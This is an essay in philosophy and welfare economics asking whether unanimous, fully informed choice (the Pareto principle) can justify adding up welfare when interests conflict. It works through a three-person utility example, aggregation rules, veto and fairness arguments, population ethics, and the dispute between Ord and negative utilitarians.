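# Can Unanimous, Fully Informed Choice Justify Adding Up Welfare When Interests Conflict?

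## What is the principle, and what is it asked to do?

The unanimous informed choice principle belongs to ethics and to welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates policies and states of society. It holds that x is better than y if everyone affected would, freely and fully informed, choose x over y. The closely related Pareto principle in economics ranks x above y when the people concerned unanimously prefer x. Economists widely accept the Pareto principle, as do social choice theorists, who study formally how individuals' rankings can be combined into a group ranking. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) starts from that acceptance and proves a new result about how hard the principle is to satisfy when outcomes are uncertain.

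The Pareto principle gained much of its standing when many economists stopped adding up welfare, a change the philosopher John Broome traces in *Modern utilitarianism*. Jeremy Bentham and his followers treated pleasure and pain as quantities that one could add across people, and they judged a society by the total. In the early twentieth century economists began to talk about preferences instead, partly because they held that preferences, unlike pleasures, were observable. But a preference shows only which of two things a person ranks higher, not by how much, and it offers no obvious basis for comparing one person with another. Many economists concluded that they could no longer add up welfare, and they were left with the Pareto principle, which needs no such comparisons. Broome thinks the principle "very weak and fairly useless" as a moral theory, because its condition so rarely holds. Lionel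 Robbins, whose 1932 book did much to bring the change about, later explained that he had never meant to banish comparisons between people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, he wanted only to make clear that they are value judgements.

### The parts of the principle

"Everyone affected" could mean everyone who cares which outcome comes about, or only those whose own lives go differently. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) gives each idea a formal definition. One state of society is the "unanimous successor" of another if everyone likes it at least as much and at least one person likes it more. It is the "liberal successor" if the same is true within some group and the change lowers the welfare of nobody outside that group. Suppose two neighbours want to swap houses and a third, who would lose nothing by it,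 disapproves. The swap passes the liberal test and fails the unanimous one. The narrower meaning of "affected" stops people from blocking changes that wouldn't make them worse off, but someone then has to decide what counts as a loss of welfare before consulting anybody. Two problems remain. Animals and infants have welfare but cannot make an informed choice, and a policy that changes who will be born has no fixed "everyone" to consult. The cases below avoid the second problem by holding the population constant.

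"Freely" excludes agreement given under threat, and "fully informed" excludes agreement that rests on ignorance or error. The second condition matters even for sensible people. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin imagines a society whose members all want a bridge, though it will redirect trade in ways that none of them has thought about. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the bridge is a good idea. Both conditions need to be spelled out in much more detail.

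The words "would choose" make the principle hypothetical, so it can apply even if nobody has actually chosen anything. The principle is also about choice, whereas the Pareto principle is about preference. The two can differ because people sometimes choose, for strategic reasons, something they do not prefer.

"Better" means better overall, from the point of view of the whole society. Broome acknowledges in *Why economics needs ethical theory* that some philosophers and economists deny that a society has an overall goodness, but he sets their doubt aside. On their view, there is nothing for the principle to describe. For everyone else, it gives only a sufficient condition. If everyone would choose x over y, then x is better. If some would not, nothing follows about which is better, and x and y need not be equally good.

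### Three people and three policies

The Pareto principle has two versions. Under weak Pareto, x is better than y if everyone prefers x. Under strong Pareto, x is better if someone prefers x and no one prefers y, and the two are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them. The second version is stronger because it applies to more cases.

In this example, a society of three people, Ann, Ben and Cal, faces three policies. The numbers are utilities, so each person prefers the policies that give them higher numbers.

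| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy Q | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Policy R | 9 | 3 | 1 |

All three prefer Q to P, so both versions of Pareto rank Q above P. The unanimous informed choice principle does too, if all three would still choose Q when free and fully informed. Neither version of Pareto ranks Q against R, because Ann prefers R, Cal prefers Q, and Ben is indifferent. If R gave Cal 3 instead of 1, Cal would be indifferent too. Strong Pareto would then rank R above Q on Ann's preference alone, but weak Pareto still would not rank them, because Ben and Cal would have no preference.

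The choice between Q and R involves a conflict of interest, because at least one person does better under each option. This assumes that people prefer what is better for them, which is not always true. The choice between P and R also involves a conflict, since Ann and Ben gain from the move to R and Cal loses. Economic life consists largely of such cases. For example, raising the interest rate helps lenders and hurts borrowers, and freer trade benefits some people and harms others. Broome even says that no practicable economic change is good for everyone. If he is even roughly right, choices like the one between P and Q are rare, and a theory that covers only such choices will offer little guidance on policy.

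Adding up the rows gives totals of 6 for P, 10 for Q and 13 for R, but whether these totals mean anything depends on what the numbers represent. Ordinal utilities represent only a person's ranking. If Ann's 2, 4 and 9 are ordinal, they mean only that she ranks R first, Q second and P last, and 2, 4 and 5 would mean the same. Yet replacing the 9 with 5 lowers R's total to 9, below Q's. The sum of ordinal utilities therefore doesn't measure anything, because it changes when the same ranking is given different numbers.

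Cardinal utility also records the relative sizes of the differences. As Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*, one can replace a utility function u by au + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive, without losing information. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, but the ratios between differences stay the same. If Ann's numbers are cardinal, her step from Q to R is two and a half times as large as her step from P to Q, whatever scale one uses.

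Even this does not justify adding up the utilities. Multiplying all of Cal's utilities by ten is a permissible rescaling, and it gives him 20 under P, 30 under Q and 10 under R. The totals become 24, 37 and 22, so R drops from first place to last. Cal's own preferences do not determine how a unit on his scale compares with a unit on Ann's. Aggregation combines different people's gains and losses into one overall judgement. Doing this by addition requires some interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's welfare, gain or loss is greater than another's.

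Until comparisons between people are introduced, the table shows only three separate rankings. Ann's 9 does not count as more than Ben's 3, and the three 2s under P do not show that the three people are equally well off. "Utility" here means a number that represents a person's preferences, but economists also use the word for wellbeing, which makes the numbers easy to misread.

### Three readings of unanimity

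People can be unanimous about x because they all prefer it, because it is better for each of them, or because they all authorise it. Mongin begins his argument against the Pareto principle by distinguishing these three cases.

On the preference reading, which is the Pareto principle proper, what counts is that everyone prefers x to y. Mongin quotes the economist Paul Samuelson's formula that individuals' preferences "are to count", and asks why they should. Some preferences only express tastes. A man's preference for reading over gymnastics does not show that he ought to read instead of exercising, or that libraries deserve more public money. Mongin sees no reason why a taste should gain authority once everybody shares it.

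The welfare reading concerns whether x makes each person's life go better. Mongin calls its rule the principle of compatible welfare: if x gives every member of society more welfare than y, the observer should choose x. He thinks the principle can be disputed, but he takes it more seriously than the preference version because welfare plainly matters morally. The two versions can conflict. A smoker may prefer to keep smoking even though stopping would be better for him overall, including the frustration of his craving. In a town of such smokers, everyone might prefer the outcome that is worse for everyone. Writers often call both versions "Pareto", which hides the difference. For instance, *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states its "Ex-Ante Pareto" condition in terms of what is at least as good for everyone, without mentioning preferences.

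The authorisation reading comes from politics. If the citizens are the source of the law, then what they decide unanimously is legitimate. In Mongin's example, every voter chooses the same candidate, but some do so for strategic reasons although they prefer a rival, and a few of them think the winner is the worst of the field. The election is valid, but the Pareto principle cannot explain why, because the voters did not share a preference for the winner. Voters also need not be thinking of their own good. Matthew Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, finds it plausible that a voting rule should respect unanimity among voters whether self-interest, morality or something else moves them. People can also share a preference without authorising anything, as when a whole population wants a bridge but nobody has asked them.

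Broome uses the same distinctions to reject the Pareto principle as untrue, calling it "an ill-begotten hybrid" in *Weighing goods* (1991). He accepts as coherent both a democratic principle, which connects what people prefer with what should come about, and a principle of general good, which connects what is good for individuals with what is good overall. The Pareto principle starts from preferences, as the first does, and draws a conclusion about general good, as the second does, and Broome thinks that these two halves do not fit together. Mongin does not go as far. He leaves room for a unanimity principle about preferences, provided that the observer also knows people's reasons for them and uses those reasons in judging. He would not apply the principle when people agree for conflicting reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity.

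The unanimous informed choice principle is open to Broome's complaint as well, since it starts from what people would choose and ends with what is better. Its defenders need a bridge between the two, and Adler describes one that has two planks. The Principle of Personal Good, a name he takes from Broome, holds that if everyone is at least as well off with x as with y, and some are strictly better off, then x is morally better. Preferentism about Well-Being holds that a person is at least as well off with x as with y if and only if she weakly prefers x (that is, prefers it or is indifferent), or would do so, and the preference is "appropriately laundered". Put them together and strong Pareto follows, for laundered preferences. When no one's laundered preference favours y and someone's favours x, no one is worse off with x and someone is better off, and so x is better. (Here everyone can rank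 the two options.)

This answers the charge of hybridity only for those who accept preferentism, which turns the preference reading into the welfare reading by definition. Adler also counts only the preferences a person would have if she were rational, well informed and self-interested. The self-interest requirement excludes much of what people care about. Broome recalls that when Greenpeace asked him for money to protect the Atlantic from oil exploration, he thought about the whales and about his responsibilities, and it never occurred to him that a clean ocean might be good for him in particular. Such a preference can be free and informed without revealing anything about the welfare of the person who holds it.

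A more cautious defender can drop Preferentism and treat choice as evidence. People often know best what is good for them, so their unanimous informed choice of x is a strong sign that x is better for each of them. The Principle of Personal Good then implies that x is better, and it does not depend on any particular theory of what a person's good consists in. *General and Personal Good* recasts the work of the economist John Harsanyi in this way, although Harsanyi himself equated a person's good with the satisfaction of her preferences. Some economists suspect paternalism in any talk of a person's good apart from her preferences. Broome answers that such talk is only more general, because it allows that preferences may determine a person's good without assuming that they do. But people can misjudge their own interests, so on this version the conclusion that x is better is only as secure as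 their judgement.

### From agreement to conflict

These disputes may not affect the choice between P and Q. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal all prefer Q, that Q is better for each of them, and that each would agree to it. Then every reading favours Q over P, but none settles the choice between Q and R.

Philosophers and economists have nonetheless drawn large conclusions from unanimity. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell used the Pareto principle to argue against giving independent weight to any notion of fairness, and the legal scholar Howard Chang responded to them in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Toby Ord rejects theories that count suffering for more than happiness by appealing to a trade-off that everyone wants. Harsanyi made the most ambitious use of unanimity. He combined the Pareto principle with the assumption that both individual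 and social preferences obey the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and proved that social utility can then be written as a sum of individual utilities.

Each of these arguments relies on something besides the agreement, and the dispute is over how much. Broome makes the general point in *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?* (2008) that if the general good is a function of people's preferences, something must determine which function it is, and at some level that cannot be another preference. Ann, Ben and Cal agree that Q is better than P. What, if anything, does that imply about Q and R?

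## What does unanimous agreement settle, and where does it stop?

The agreement about P and Q implies nothing about Q and R. The unanimous informed choice principle applies only when everyone, if informed, would choose the same option. When interests conflict, people who choose what is better for them will not unanimously choose either option. Someone who accepts the principle can therefore still hold that R is better than Q, that Q is better than R, that the two are equally good, or that neither is better and they are not equally good.

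People sometimes choose against their own interests. Ann might choose Q over R because she thinks her gain of 5 would not justify Cal's loss of 2. She and Cal would then both favour Q, with Ben indifferent. But Ann would have chosen by weighing her gain against Cal's loss, which is the kind of judgement the principle was supposed to support.

### A proof that Pareto implies no aggregation rule

If strong Pareto implied that R is better than Q, every rule that satisfies it would rank R above Q. To refute this, we need only one rule that satisfies strong Pareto and ranks Q above R. Likewise, a rule that satisfies it and ranks R above Q is enough to show that strong Pareto doesn't imply that Q is better. For the proof, let the numbers in the table measure welfare on one common scale, so that we can compare Ann, Ben and Cal.

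The first rule, the plain sum, adds up everyone's utilities. The second, the weighted sum, does the same but counts Cal's utility a hundred times. The third, leximin, gives priority to the worst off. It compares the lowest utility under each policy, whoever has it, and ranks the policy where that utility is higher first. If the lowest utilities are equal, it compares the second lowest, and so on.

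| Rule | P | Q | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 6 | 10 | 13 | R, Q, P |
| Sum with Cal counted a hundred times | 204 | 307 | 112 | Q, P, R |
| Leximin (lowest utility) | 2 | 3 | 1 | Q, P, R |

All three rules satisfy strong Pareto. If no one has less utility under x than under y and someone has more, x has the larger plain sum, and also the larger weighted sum because every weight is positive. Leximin compares the two options' utilities, each listed from lowest to highest. Each number on x's list is at least as high as the number in the same place on y's list, and at least one is higher because x's total is larger. Leximin therefore ranks x above y, since x has the higher number at the first place where the lists differ. If everyone has the same utility under both options, all three rules rank them as equal.

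Yet the plain sum puts R first and the other two rules put it last. Strong Pareto therefore doesn't imply that R is better or worse than Q. It doesn't imply that they are equal either, since none of the three rules ranks them as equal.

Leximin and the weighted sum agree here only because Cal is the one who does badly under R. If Ann and Cal changed places under R, so that she had 1 and he had 9, the weighted sum for R would be 904 and R would come first, while leximin would still put it last. The weighted sum therefore violates anonymity, the requirement that swapping who gets which welfare level makes no moral difference. Most people would reject the weighted sum for that reason, but strong Pareto does not rule it out.

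The result extends to every conflict of interest. A weighted sum can rank either x or y first if it gives enough weight to someone who does better under that option. Both rankings satisfy strong Pareto, so strong Pareto cannot determine which option is better, even if a million people would gain a great deal from x and one person would lose a little. Requiring choices to be free and fully informed makes no difference, because one can stipulate that the numbers already represent what each person would choose under those conditions.

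In *Pareto versus Welfare*, Robert Hockett (2008) argues that the Pareto principle is not enough on its own to build a measure of social welfare. Anyone building one must also decide whose preferences to include and how to combine them, and Hockett argues that both decisions rest on a principle of fair distribution that binds people whatever they prefer. The proof above supports his claim about combining preferences.

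He also makes the stronger claim that a complete social evaluation must violate Pareto when "better" just means "preferred". To support this, he counts the correct standard of fairness among the things that make a state of the world better, so two states can differ in value even when each person's preferences are satisfied equally well in both. A defender of Pareto can reject that step, because the rule for judging outcomes need not itself be a feature of the outcomes.

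### How rare agreement is

How much guidance the Pareto principle gives depends on how often people agree. Suppose each of n people is equally likely to prefer x or y, independently of the others. The probability that they all prefer x is (1/2)^n, and the same is true of y, so they agree with probability 2^(1−n). That is 1/4 for three people, 1/512 for ten, and less than one in 10^29 for a hundred.

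Real preferences are not random. Nearly everyone prefers clean water to dirty water. But unanimity is hard to reach even when opinion leans heavily one way. If each person independently has a 99 per cent chance of favouring x, the probability that all thousand people in a town favour it is about 0.00004. And when people divide a fixed sum of money and each wants more for himself, they can never all prefer one division to another, because any change gives somebody less.

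### Treating unranked options as equally good

Strong Pareto therefore ranks some pairs of options and leaves many others unranked. Marc Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy's *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian* starts from this incompleteness and studies how equity requirements could complete the ranking. This openly adds a further moral premise. It would be easier to complete the ranking with a convention about what to do when people disagree.

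One convention is to call unranked options equally good. P and R would then be equally good, since Cal prefers P and the others prefer R. R and Q would also be equally good. It would follow that P and Q are equally good, but everyone prefers Q to P.

To keep the convention, one could deny that equality carries over from one pair to the next. Norihito Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, recalls R. Duncan Luce's example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste a tiny amount of extra sugar. She is indifferent between each cup and the next, but not between the first cup and one with thousands of such additions. Her indifference fails to carry over because each difference is too small for her to notice. That explanation does not apply to P and R, where Ann's utility rises from 2 to 9 and Cal's falls by half. If two options are equal, improving one should put it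 ahead of the other. Q improves on P for everybody, but Pareto still does not rank Q against R. So P and R were not equal to begin with, only unranked by Pareto.

### Giving everyone a veto

Another convention is to leave things as they are unless everyone agrees to a change, which gives each person a veto. If P is in force, all three people will agree to move to Q. If Q is in force, Cal will veto a move to R, and if R is in force, Ann will veto a move to Q, so with the same preferences the group will keep whichever of the two it already has. A ranking of outcomes by how good they are cannot depend on the starting point, because if R is better than Q, it is better whichever came first.

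*Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* separates two complaints about the veto and accepts that together they are a serious challenge. The first is that the options do not compete on equal terms, since one person can keep the status quo but only the whole group can replace it. The second is that people do not compete on equal terms either, since those who like the present arrangement, however few, can impose it on everybody else.

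The best-known defence of unanimity as a decision rule is *The Calculus of Consent*, in which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask which voting rule a self-interested person would accept in advance. Their chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* points out that collective decisions can impose costs on others, just as private actions do when a factory emits smoke. Under majority rule, the minority must put up with actions that it can neither prevent nor claim compensation for. Buchanan and Tullock imagine several owners drilling into a shared pool of oil. An owner with more modern equipment than the rest may want the group to limit drilling but lose the vote on what the limits should be. Only a requirement of unanimous consent guarantees that he will not bear such a loss. They conclude that a rational person would always support that requirement if reaching decisions cost nothing.

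Buchanan took much of this from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. In a tribute at the 1986 Nobel banquet, he said Wicksell had seen a contradiction in treating individuals as the ultimate sources of value and then judging the economy by a standard that is not theirs. In a passage quoted in McGraw Hill's *Economics (McConnell)*, Wicksell argues that if public spending promises more utility than it costs, there will always in theory be some way of sharing the cost that everyone can approve. So Wicksell, and later Buchanan and Tullock, have people vote on a policy together with the payments that go with it. For example, Ann could offer Cal something in return for his vote for R.

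But reaching decisions takes time and effort, and unanimity can require a great deal of both. Each person's consent is worth as much to the group as the whole gain from agreement, because without it nobody gains anything. Each person therefore has a reason to hide how much he wants the agreement and to hold out for a larger share. Buchanan and Tullock expect the time and effort needed to rise with the size of the group, probably at an increasing rate. As an example of a remedy, they describe how some towns let the owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property block an exception to a zoning plan. Getting the consent of 80 per cent is much easier than getting everyone's, since an owner who holds out for more compensation knows that the others may settle without him. A rational person would therefore accept less than unanimity for many decisions, and Buchanan and Tullock think that everybody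 might agree to that in advance.

Hold-outs also make a failed vote hard to interpret. Buchanan and Tullock suggest that an economist who believes a policy would benefit everyone should test that belief by seeking consensus, and count a failure to agree as evidence against it. But a person who would gain from the policy may refuse because he hopes to gain more, so his refusal is only weak evidence that the policy would harm him.

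Requiring slightly less than unanimity solves the problem of hold-outs, but Sakamoto notes that a rule requiring the support of all but one person can rank options in a circle. Suppose ten people rank ten options, numbered 1 to 10. The first person ranks them in order from 1 to 10, the second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts 1 and 2 last, and so on. Nine of the ten people prefer option 1 to option 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on down to 10, but nine also prefer 10 to 1.

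A unanimity rule favours whatever is in place, because anyone can veto a change. In the foreword to Buchanan and Tullock's book, Robert Tollison calls the early charge that it favoured the status quo shortsighted, because the book inspired so much research on alternatives to ordinary majority voting. That is a fair defence of the book's influence, but it does not remove the rule's bias. Buchanan and Tullock themselves separate the rule from claims about which outcomes are better. They write that the welfare economist who stops at Pareto does not normally call other changes undesirable, but "is simply silent on such matters". A veto can therefore block a change that the Pareto criterion does not judge either way.

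### Does Pareto exclude fairness?

Kaplow and Shavell appeal to agreement to defend a form of welfarism, the view that how good a state of society is depends only on the utilities of the people in it. A non-welfarist also gives independent weight to something else, such as whether punishments fit crimes. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they proved that every non-welfarist view conflicts with weak Pareto if it is continuous. Roughly, continuity means that a small enough change in the amount of some good changes the overall rating only slightly.

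They had explained the proof in ordinary language a year earlier in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (2000). Their example uses the principle that wrongdoers should compensate their victims, and compares two legal regimes. Under Fair, wrongdoers pay compensation. Under Unfair, they pay higher fines to the state instead and victims receive social insurance, so that everyone is exactly as well off as under Fair. If fairness has any weight of its own, Fair must get the higher rating in at least one such pair. The difference between the two ratings is d.

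Unfair-II is the same as Unfair except that its administration costs slightly less and everyone receives an equal share of the saving, perhaps a penny each. By continuity, some saving is small enough to raise the rating by less than d, so Fair still has a higher rating than Unfair-II. But everyone is better off under Unfair-II than under Unfair, and hence better off than under Fair. The view therefore ranks Fair above a regime that everyone prefers, which weak Pareto forbids.

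The argument doesn't need the penny if we assume strong Pareto. Everyone is indifferent between Fair and Unfair, so strong Pareto requires the two to be equally good. That gives someone who cares about fairness for its own sake an immediate reason to doubt strong Pareto's indifference clause. Kaplow and Shavell managed to conclude that Fair and Unfair are equally good from weak Pareto, which has no such clause.

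In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, Chang (2000) accepts the proof but rejects its continuity assumption. One could rank options by welfare and use fairness only to break ties. That view ranks Fair above Unfair and Unfair-II above Fair, so it satisfies weak Pareto without being welfarist. Kaplow and Shavell reply that nobody should take seriously a notion of fairness that a billionth of a cent could override.

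Chang has a better example, in which people have a right to the fair outcome that only all of them together can waive. Everyone would rather have the penny, so they waive the right. If one person objected, fairness would take priority over any saving, however large. Consent often works this way. Whether a person may borrow her neighbour's bicycle depends on whether the neighbour agrees, even if the neighbour could easily have decided the other way. Kaplow and Shavell describe continuity as little more than logical consistency, but Chang's view is consistent and gives fairness considerable weight.

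Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang objected in 2003 that the theorem covers only one society at a time, with one fixed set of utility functions. Welfarism as social choice theorists usually define it also requires that the same rule apply whatever people's utility functions are. In their 2004 reply, Kaplow and Shavell agreed that ruling out different rules for different societies takes further assumptions. They considered the point irrelevant because the principles of fairness they were attacking already depend on more than utilities within a single society. They are right about those principles, but the objection still leaves room for fairness as a reason for choosing one rule over another.

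Even if the theorem succeeds completely, it does not determine how to combine the utilities. The plain sum, the weighted sum and leximin are all welfarist. The two sums are also continuous, yet they rank Q and R differently. Requiring anonymity would exclude the weighted sum but would still allow multiplying the utilities, provided that they are all positive and zero has a fixed meaning. The products are 36 for Q and 27 for R, so multiplying ranks Q higher, whereas the plain sum ranks R higher. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge in a footnote that their framework permits a utilitarian or an egalitarian distribution and does not even formally exclude giving more "to Joe because he is tall".

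### Who counts as "everyone"?

Suppose now that Cal is an infant or a dog, and so can't make an informed choice. If "everyone" includes only those who can, he is excluded and the conflicts disappear. Ann and Ben both prefer R to P. Ann prefers R to Q and Ben is indifferent, so strong Pareto ranks R above Q as well. R becomes the best policy by agreement, although it leaves Cal worse off than P or Q would.

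We therefore have to decide whom to count before we can appeal to unanimity, and the unanimity of those already counted cannot justify that decision. Hockett observes that most theorists of social welfare leave out animals' preferences, and he suspects that this is "not merely because the animals have not asked".

A guardian choosing on Cal's behalf could find that R is worse for him than Q, but she would need some idea of what makes his life go well, and she cannot get it from his informed choices. Asking what Cal would choose if he understood the options is not much easier, because an infant who could understand tax policy would no longer have an infant's needs, so his choice might not suit Cal as he is.

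People who will be born whatever happens raise the same difficulty, since someone must speak for them, but people whose existence depends on the choice raise a worse one, because there may be no level of welfare to compare. A natural extension of Pareto leaves them out of the comparison. It says that x is better than y if someone prefers x and nobody prefers y, and it treats a person who would not exist under one of the options as preferring neither. Sakamoto recounts an example by the philosopher Larry Temkin in which this extension ranks options in a cycle. Each comparison in the example rests on just one person's preference, so Sakamoto tries a much more cautious version, in which all but one of the possible people must prefer x and the remaining person must not prefer y. He proves that this version also produces a cycle for any number of people above one. For three people, his proof gives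 the following six states, where a dash means that the person never exists.

| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | – |
| C | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 2 | – | 4 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| F | – | 4 | 2 |

Persons 1 and 2 both do better in A than in B, and Person 3 has no preference because he does not exist in B. So A is better than B. In the same way B is better than C, C than D, D than E, and E than F. But Persons 2 and 3 both do better in F than in A, so F is better than A.

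One can avoid the circle by applying Pareto only when the same people exist under both options. Sakamoto thinks this makes the principle nearly useless for judging policies that affect future generations, because many such policies change who will be born. One can also give non-existence a value, replacing the dashes with numbers. If the value comes from each person's own preference about existing, somebody has to guess the preferences of people who have not been born. If it is instead the welfare level at which a life becomes worth adding, set the same for everyone, the theory has to compare welfare between people, which economists had adopted Pareto to avoid.

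## Does a trade-off everyone accepts for themselves justify one imposed between people?

People often accept some pain for a larger benefit to themselves. If such a trade is good for one person, a society may seem justified in making the same trade when one member bears the pain and another gets the benefit. A dispute between negative and classical utilitarians is a good test of that inference. Negative utilitarians give suffering more weight than happiness, while classical utilitarians give equal amounts of each equal weight.

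### Ord's worse-for-everyone argument

Ord sorts versions of negative utilitarianism by how much they discount happiness. On the absolute version, only suffering counts. On lexical versions, happiness also counts, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering or, in some versions, suffering beyond a threshold. On weak negative utilitarianism, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but it takes more than an equal amount.

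Ord thinks one argument defeats them all. People go to the gym, or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre on time, and such trades seem to improve their lives. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness, where the units measure how much each contributes to a person's wellbeing. Everyone comes out 5 units ahead. But if happiness matters morally only a tenth as much as suffering, the happiness counts for 1 and the suffering for 5. The theory therefore ranks the trade as worse than no trade, and Ord concludes that it would oblige us to prevent something in everyone's interest.

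Giving suffering a smaller extra weight only changes the example. If suffering counts one and a half times as much as happiness, 5 units of suffering are acceptable in exchange for 10 units of happiness but not for 7, because 7 is less than 7.5.

Ord measures happiness and suffering on a scale of wellbeing because the only other common scale he can think of is moral value. On that scale, a unit of suffering is by definition as bad as a unit of happiness is good, so weak negative utilitarianism would be the same as classical utilitarianism.

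If everyone's choice is free and fully informed, the unanimous informed choice principle implies that the trade is better. So does the Principle of Personal Good, since the trade is better for each person. This argument doesn't compare people with one another or add anything up across them. A negative utilitarian who ranks the trade as worse must give up both principles or dispute the description of the case.

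### Is the trade really good for everyone?

Simon Knutsson (2016) disputes the description, as does Magnus Vinding in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022). Both suggest that the extra weight of suffering may be part of welfare itself. Suppose the units measure how intense an experience feels, and suffering is three times as bad for a person as equally intense happiness is good for her. Then 5 units of suffering lower her welfare by 15, while 10 units of happiness raise it by only 10. The trade makes her worse off, so opposing it is in her interest.

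This reply to Ord's objection works only if suffering has the same extra weight in morality as it has in the person's own good. Suppose it counts three times as much for her and four times as much morally. Accepting 5 units of suffering for 17 units of happiness then benefits her, because 17 is more than 3 × 5 = 15, but the theory still condemns the trade, because 17 is less than 4 × 5 = 20. If the two weights are equal, the theory adds up people's welfare as classical utilitarianism does, and the remaining disagreement is about what makes a life go well. Under preferentism, people's own preferences would settle that disagreement, and they want the trade.

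Knutsson also offers a more drastic response, which is to deny that anything is good or bad *for* an individual. On that view, the trade cannot be better for everyone, but everyone still chooses it, so the unanimous informed choice principle still applies.

Both critics doubt that the everyday examples trade suffering for happiness, because exercise prevents illness and missing the play would bring regret. Knutsson gives a clearer example of such a trade, in which a person lets a medical company make her ill for pay and spends the money on champagne instead of a decent sparkling wine. He thinks it reasonable to call her choice imprudent. These objections weaken Ord's evidence that pure trades are common, but his argument requires only that one be possible. Vinding adds that negative utilitarians would rarely interfere in practice, because constant paternalism would do more harm than good,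 though they would still have to rank the trade as worse.

Vinding also reverses the example by imagining that everyone refuses to undergo 5 units of intense suffering for 10 units of intense pleasure, an exchange a classical utilitarian counts as a gain. By Ord's reasoning, classical utilitarianism would then work against everyone. Ord could say that these people misjudge their own good, but someone who accepts the unanimous informed choice principle would have to side with them if their choice were free and fully informed. Unanimity therefore gives no special support to counting happiness and suffering equally. The reply succeeds against anyone who fixes the exchange rate without regard to what people would choose, but not against a utilitarian who takes each person's rate from that person's own informed preferences.

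### Do the moments of a life agree?

Vinding also replies that the trade may not be unanimous. If we treat each moment of experience as a separate unit, the five moments that contain suffering gain nothing from happiness at other moments. On this view, interests can conflict within a single life.

But the painful moments at the dentist's aren't compensated either, since the benefit is less pain later. Vinding accepts that it is worth enduring some discomfort to avoid more of it. So the lack of compensation cannot be what is wrong with Ord's trade. The difference must be that the dentist reduces suffering whereas Ord's trade adds happiness, and Ord and Vinding disagree about whether that difference matters so much.

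Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, agrees that the trade in Ord's example is acceptable, and perhaps even good, if everyone endorses it at every moment, including the painful ones. He objects only when someone withdraws that endorsement. He imagines someone who agrees to ten minutes of excruciating pain for a later reward. This person stands by the decision for nine and a half minutes, but in the worst half-minute is overwhelmed by agony and wishes he had never agreed. Tomasik's "consent-based" negative utilitarianism gives that half-minute priority and rejects the trade.

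This is the most persuasive of the replies, because "everyone wants it" does not specify when they want it. But agreement does not justify giving the half-minute priority, since the person wanted to go ahead the rest of the time. Tomasik himself regards comparisons between moments as arbitrary in the same way as comparisons between people, and he would not let a few brief moments of despair condemn an otherwise good life. It is also unclear when the person is informed, since he may be unable to think about the reward while in agony or to imagine the agony while at ease.

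### When Ann suffers and Ben gains

Suppose Ord is right about the case in which everyone gains. Now suppose Ann suffers the 5 units while Ben receives the 10. Assume both would otherwise be at zero, and the units measure their welfare on a common scale.

| | Ann | Ben | Plain sum | Sum with welfare below zero counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each suffers 5 and gains 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
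| Ann suffers 5 and Ben gains 10 | −5 | 10 | 5 | −5 |

If Ann chooses what is better for her, she will refuse to suffer for Ben's gain, so Ord's appeal to unanimity no longer applies. Both trades increase the plain sum. The rule in the last column first works out each person's overall welfare, then gives extra weight to anyone below zero. Under this rule, the trade that each person makes for herself or himself is an improvement, but the one that makes Ann suffer for Ben is not. The rule satisfies anonymity, and it satisfies strong Pareto because raising anyone's welfare raises the weighted total. Someone can therefore accept everything in Ord's argument and still give special weight to people who are badly off.

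A defender of the plain sum might answer that Ann and Ben could take turns. If Ben later suffers 5 so that Ann can gain 10, both end up at 5, and both would choose the pair of trades over no trade. Derek Parfit used a similar idea against the principle that one person should get an extra year of life rather than any number of other people getting an extra minute each. *Separateness of Persons*, an online article co-written by Richard Yetter Chappell, describes his example. If a community of just over a million people applied the principle once for each person, everyone would gain a year. If everyone else got a minute each time instead, everyone would gain about two years.

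Everyone does better in the long run if the community allows many small benefits to outweigh one large one. But it does not follow that a single trade is justified when no others will balance it. To justify the single trade, the article assumes that the value of each choice is independent of the other choices. The rule in the last column of the table violates this assumption. Ann's sacrifice alone scores −5 but the two sacrifices together score 10, so the value of her sacrifice depends on whether she also gets a turn to benefit.

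### The separateness of persons

The idea that trade-offs between lives differ from trade-offs within a life is much older than this dispute. Bastian Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, traces it to Richard Price, who in 1758 asked what difference a utilitarian could see between giving one being more enjoyment than suffering and making many beings miserable so that a greater number could be happy.

The best-known version of the objection is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). Rawls objects to a society weighing gains and losses across its members as one person weighs a loss now against a greater gain later, though the extension can seem natural. He says it relies on imagining an impartial spectator who experiences everyone's desires as if they were his own and organises them into a single system. Because this treats many people as if they were one, he concludes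 that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Harsanyi argues for social sums differently, starting from individual choices under risk.

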